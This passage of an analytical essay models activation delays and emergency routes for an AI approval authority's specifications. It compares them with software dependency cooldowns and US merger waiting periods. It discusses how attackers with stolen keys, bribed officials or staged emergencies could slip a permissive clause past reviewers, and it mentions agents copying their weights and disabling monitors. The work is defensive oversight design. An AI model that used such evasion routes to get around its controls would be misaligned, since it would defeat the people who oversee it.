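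Catastrophic losses cause another problem for the model. With aL at 1,000,000, the blind spot alone accounts for an expected loss of 100,000, while a 22-day wait adds 220. Finding reviewers who can see what the present ones miss, or adding a separate safeguard such as a slow outgoing connection, would then matter more than choosing between a 22-day and a 30-day wait. If the loss could be the end of civilisation, it isn't clear what value L should have.

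### Software that waits before updating

Programmers have been trying out waiting periods on a large scale, though not in a controlled way. Most programs depend on packages that other people publish in registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A new version becomes available worldwide within seconds, and an automated tool may install it before anyone has read it. Attackers exploit this by stealing a maintainer's login and publishing a malicious version. A "dependency cooldown" makes the tool ignore any version that is less than a few days old.

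William Woodruff, a programmer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. He looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that waiting a week would reduce exposure by 80–90% (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). In eight of the ten, the attacker had less than a week before discovery, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

Some attacks were much shorter than that. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that stayed up for about two hours. Together, those packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* says a 2026 attack on the package Axios was discovered after roughly three hours, and calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked it completely.

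These figures are encouraging, but they cover only attacks that somebody discovered. The list can't include still-hidden backdoors, so it can't be used to estimate q. Prominent packages also have more people watching them. The package that lasted 1,216 days in the 2020 survey had been abandoned before an attacker took it over.

The attacks on the list also tend to be the easiest to notice. A maintainer whose login has been stolen knows that she didn't publish the new version. One participant in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* thought the whole purpose of a cooldown was to give the maintainer time to raise the alarm. A malicious maintainer won't raise it, which a contributor to another discussion, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, called the "nightmare scenario". Similarly, officials at a signing authority would soon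 notice an approval that none of them had signed, but a bribed official would say nothing.

Honest mistakes take longest to find. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable package on npm and the publication of the vulnerability. If people found these flaws at a constant rate, they would find about 1% of them during a 30-day wait. Nobody pays reviewers to study most npm packages, so an AI authority should do far better. But if Approval 217's loose clause was a drafting error, it is more like these flaws than like malware that steals passwords.

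### How long the tools wait

The idea spread quickly. By Nesbitt's count, five JavaScript package managers added some form of cooldown within six months, starting with pnpm in September 2025. npm's own tool followed in February 2026. The main Python installers now have the feature as well, and Ruby's Bundler got it in June 2026. The built-in waits vary enormously:

| Tool | Wait unless the user changes it |
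|---|---|
| VS Code, a program editor, for automatic extension updates | 2 hours |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | 3 days |
| Snyk, for automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days, which users can't change |

Seven days is the usual recommendation. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before Dependabot had a default wait. By the end of April 2026, 135 had turned on the cooldown feature, and 64.3% of the general delays they set were exactly seven days. Of the 75 projects that acted purely for security reasons, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker. One such checker, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than seven days, so most of these projects probably copied the number. An AI authority's first choice of D might persist in the same way,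 whether or not anyone had calculated it.

The way a tool implements a waiting period can defeat it. When a version is too new, pnpm by default adds it to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from when a programmer committed the code, so a version committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. An approval's wait would have the same loophole if it started at signature instead of publication.

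### If everybody waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work because other people install the new version first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, the malicious version might go undetected for that week and then infect everyone at once.

Woodruff replies that some people will always want the latest version, and that security companies have a financial reason to find malware before it reaches anyone. In a forum thread about Paterson's essay, Woodruff pointed out that scanners had caught recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM. The attacks had victims, but the scanners didn't depend on them to detect the attacks.

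This objection is stronger for AI approvals, because there are no early users during a compulsory wait. Suppose readers contribute 0.2 of the total Λ of 0.5, and users who notice something going wrong contribute the other 0.3. A wait that applies to everyone removes the 0.3, and the chance of stopping a bad approval in seven days falls from 86% to 63%. Getting back to 86% would take a 16-day wait, or enough extra reviewers to make up the difference.

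Paterson proposes an "upload queue", in which the registry itself holds back each new version while scanners examine it and volunteers try it out. An activation delay is similar, and an authority could also use volunteers. They could run agents under a pending approval in a data centre with no outside connection and watch what the agents tried to do. But these tests could miss behaviour that starts only after the delay. Datadog Security Labs warns that patient attackers may program their malware to stay inactive until the wait is over. A specification could likewise contain an exemption that begins on a future date, which a careful reader would notice even if the volunteers saw nothing unusual.

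### Why American mergers have to wait

US competition law has required a wait before some mergers for almost fifty years. Before 1976, the government mostly challenged mergers after they had happened. In the best-known case, El Paso Natural Gas bought a company that was about to compete with it in California. The government won in the Supreme Court after seven years, and undoing the purchase took another ten. Meanwhile, El Paso made an estimated $10 million a year from the company it had illegally bought, according to Baer (1996), who ran the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

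Companies had good reason to complete a doubtful merger quietly and then drag out the lawsuit. From 1956 to 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but sought court orders to stop only 50 of them, and Baer infers that it usually found out too late. Even winning didn't help the government much, because by then the two businesses had combined their staff and equipment and were hard to separate.

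Under its 1969 programme, the FTC required companies to report their mergers but couldn't make them wait, so they could close the deal while officials were still gathering information. This was in effect a log without an activation delay, and Baer says it proved inadequate.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 introduced a waiting period for large mergers. Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days, or 15 for some deals, before closing. If officials want more information, they send a "second request" for documents. The companies then can't close until they have substantially complied and, typically, waited another 30 days, so responding slowly only delays their own deal.

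The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* shows that the longer wait rarely applies. Officials could have sent a second request for 1,944 deals that year and did so for 41, or 2.1%. An AI authority could likewise set a short wait for every approval and a longer one for any that worries a reviewer. If 2.1% of approvals had to wait an extra 60 days, the average wait would rise by only 1.3 days.

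Companies can also ask for "early termination", which lets them close a deal as soon as officials are satisfied. In 2025 the agencies granted 265 of 911 such requests. An AI authority's reviewers could also end a wait early, once each had signed a verdict. But outsiders would then lose the rest of their reading time, and developers would press the reviewers to sign quickly.

### What happened when small deals stopped giving notice

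In 2001 the United States raised the size at which a merger had to be reported from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared deals that the change exempted with larger ones that still had to be reported. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Companies seem to have known that regulators were unlikely to investigate these deals.

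Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the number of mergers rose but points out that Wollmann hadn't shown the extra ones did harm. Some might have been good for customers. The government blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after it, too few to infer much from about enforcement.

*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later paper by Wollmann, answers part of this criticism for one industry, kidney dialysis, where clinics are small and patients have to use one nearby. It covers about 4,000 changes of ownership from 1996 to 2017, roughly half of them exempt from notice. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic nearly 90% of the time. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly.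 After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points, from 86%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government an extra $10 million. The estimate excludes the companies' compliance costs.

Exempt deals require neither notice nor a wait, so these studies can't separate their effects. The failure of the 1969 programme suggests that notice alone wouldn't have been enough. The FTC also has staff whose job is to read the filings, which a public log doesn't automatically have.

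For AI approvals, this means being very careful with exemptions. Approval 217 changed just one clause, so an exemption for "minor revisions" could have let it skip the wait. Developers would also soon learn to present each change as minor, or to split a major one into several small ones.

### When the wait protects the flaw

The hardest case for a waiting rule is an urgent fix. Suppose Approval 217 got through its wait, and agents are already running under it when a reviewer understands the clause. The authority writes a corrected version, Approval 218. With a nine-day wait, devices would accept the old approval for nine more days, and anyone could find the flaw by comparing the two texts. roc, a commenter on Brockmeier's article, makes this point about ordinary software. Language models can now quickly work out whether a change fixes a security flaw and write an attack that exploits the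 flaw.

Releasing a fix quietly before announcing the flaw helps only if people install it before the announcement. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Maven, a system for sharing Java packages, and found that projects usually updated too late because they followed their own routines.

The authority can avoid much of the problem by withdrawing 217 at once and letting only its replacement wait. Devices would return to the previous specification, which banned copying altogether. This would inconvenience companies that rely on maintenance transfers, but they could manage for nine days. A faster way to approve the replacement is necessary if stopping their programs would be dangerous, or if every earlier specification has the same flaw.

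*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar dilemma for people who run computer systems. A new patch may have bugs, but waiting to apply it gives attackers time to get in. The earlier model can include the risk of waiting by adding the daily cost of the unfixed flaw to c. If that raises c from 10 to 100, the best wait falls from 8.6 days to 4. If c is above about 190, activating the fix immediately costs less than any wait.

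That calculation assumes that urgent approvals are no more likely to be bad than others. They probably are more likely to be bad, because people write fixes in a hurry and an attacker will choose the route with the fewest checks. If c is 200 but a is five times higher, the best wait rises back to almost six days.

The authority shouldn't be able to declare its own approvals urgent, either. On Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, uploaders give each package an urgency label that affects how long it waits, and another of Brockmeier's readers asked what would stop an attacker from marking a package urgent. Paterson suggests faster review instead of less review, with the automated checks still running to the end. In the model, doubling Λ gives an 86% chance of catching a bad approval in four days instead of seven, but it doesn't reduce q.

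### A fast route that can only tighten

One emergency rule would let a new specification skip the wait if it only adds restrictions. Devices would check the authority's proof that the new specification permits nothing the current one prohibits. A corrected Approval 218 that only deleted the exemption would qualify. A thief with the signing key couldn't use this rule to let an agent copy itself.

But he could use it to stop every device, because a specification that no program can satisfy is the tightest possible and would pass the check. A corrupt official could more subtly add a requirement that one company meets and its competitors fail.

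A restriction can also make things less safe, even though it permits nothing new. For example, if a monitoring program needs to read an agent's memory to see what the agent is doing, a rule that no program may read another program's memory would shut down the monitor and leave the agent running. Devices could guard against this by rejecting any emergency rule that the approved monitoring programs don't satisfy.

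A new version has to be compared with the specification now in force. If the authority has withdrawn 217 and devices have gone back to its predecessor, a new version that is tighter than 217 might still be looser than the predecessor.

### More signatures, or a short life

Some urgent fixes have to loosen a rule, for example when an error in a specification prevents a hospital's system from sending alarms. The authority could require more signatures than usual for these fixes.

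Suppose an ordinary approval needs three of five keyholders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each key, independently. The attacker then has about a 0.1% chance of being able to sign an ordinary approval. If an emergency approval needs all five keyholders, that chance drops to about one in three million. But if each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, all five will be available only 59% of the time, so a real emergency approval might be delayed. Requiring four of the five raises the chance that enough keyholders are available to 92%, and also prevents any one keyholder from blocking a real fix.

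The attacker would do better to create an emergency than to go after the keys. He could publish a working attack on a real flaw and, an hour later, have an apparently helpful expert offer a complete fix with a bad clause in it. Five honest people under pressure might all sign it. Beanstalk's attacker also used an emergency procedure, and borrowed the votes to reach the large majority it required.

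A short expiry limits the damage from such a mistake. An emergency approval could take effect immediately but expire after three days. That helps when harm builds up slowly, but not against an agent that can copy its weights in minutes. The authority could also sign a new emergency approval every three days and never go through the normal wait. Banning renewals wouldn't prevent this, because the authority could change a few words and call the approval new. A yearly limit on total emergency days would be harder to evade, although an attacker could try to use up the allowance before a real emergency.

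Expiry is also a problem for the tightening route. If an emergency restriction never lapses, a thief's impossible specification stays in force until a replacement has completed its full wait. But if a genuine restriction lapses, the original flaw returns. The authority could log the permanent version on the same day as the temporary one. With a nine-day wait and a temporary version that lasts 14 days, the permanent version would take effect before the temporary one lapsed. If reviewers objected to the permanent version, the temporary one would still lapse.

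Overseers also need to know how often the authority uses a fast route. The FTC publishes every early termination it grants, so outsiders can see when an exception has become routine. In fiscal year 2016 the agencies granted 1,102, covering 60% of reported deals. That did little harm if officials had finished reviewing those deals, but if an AI authority used an emergency route for 60% of its approvals, most approvals would take effect before reviewers had read them.
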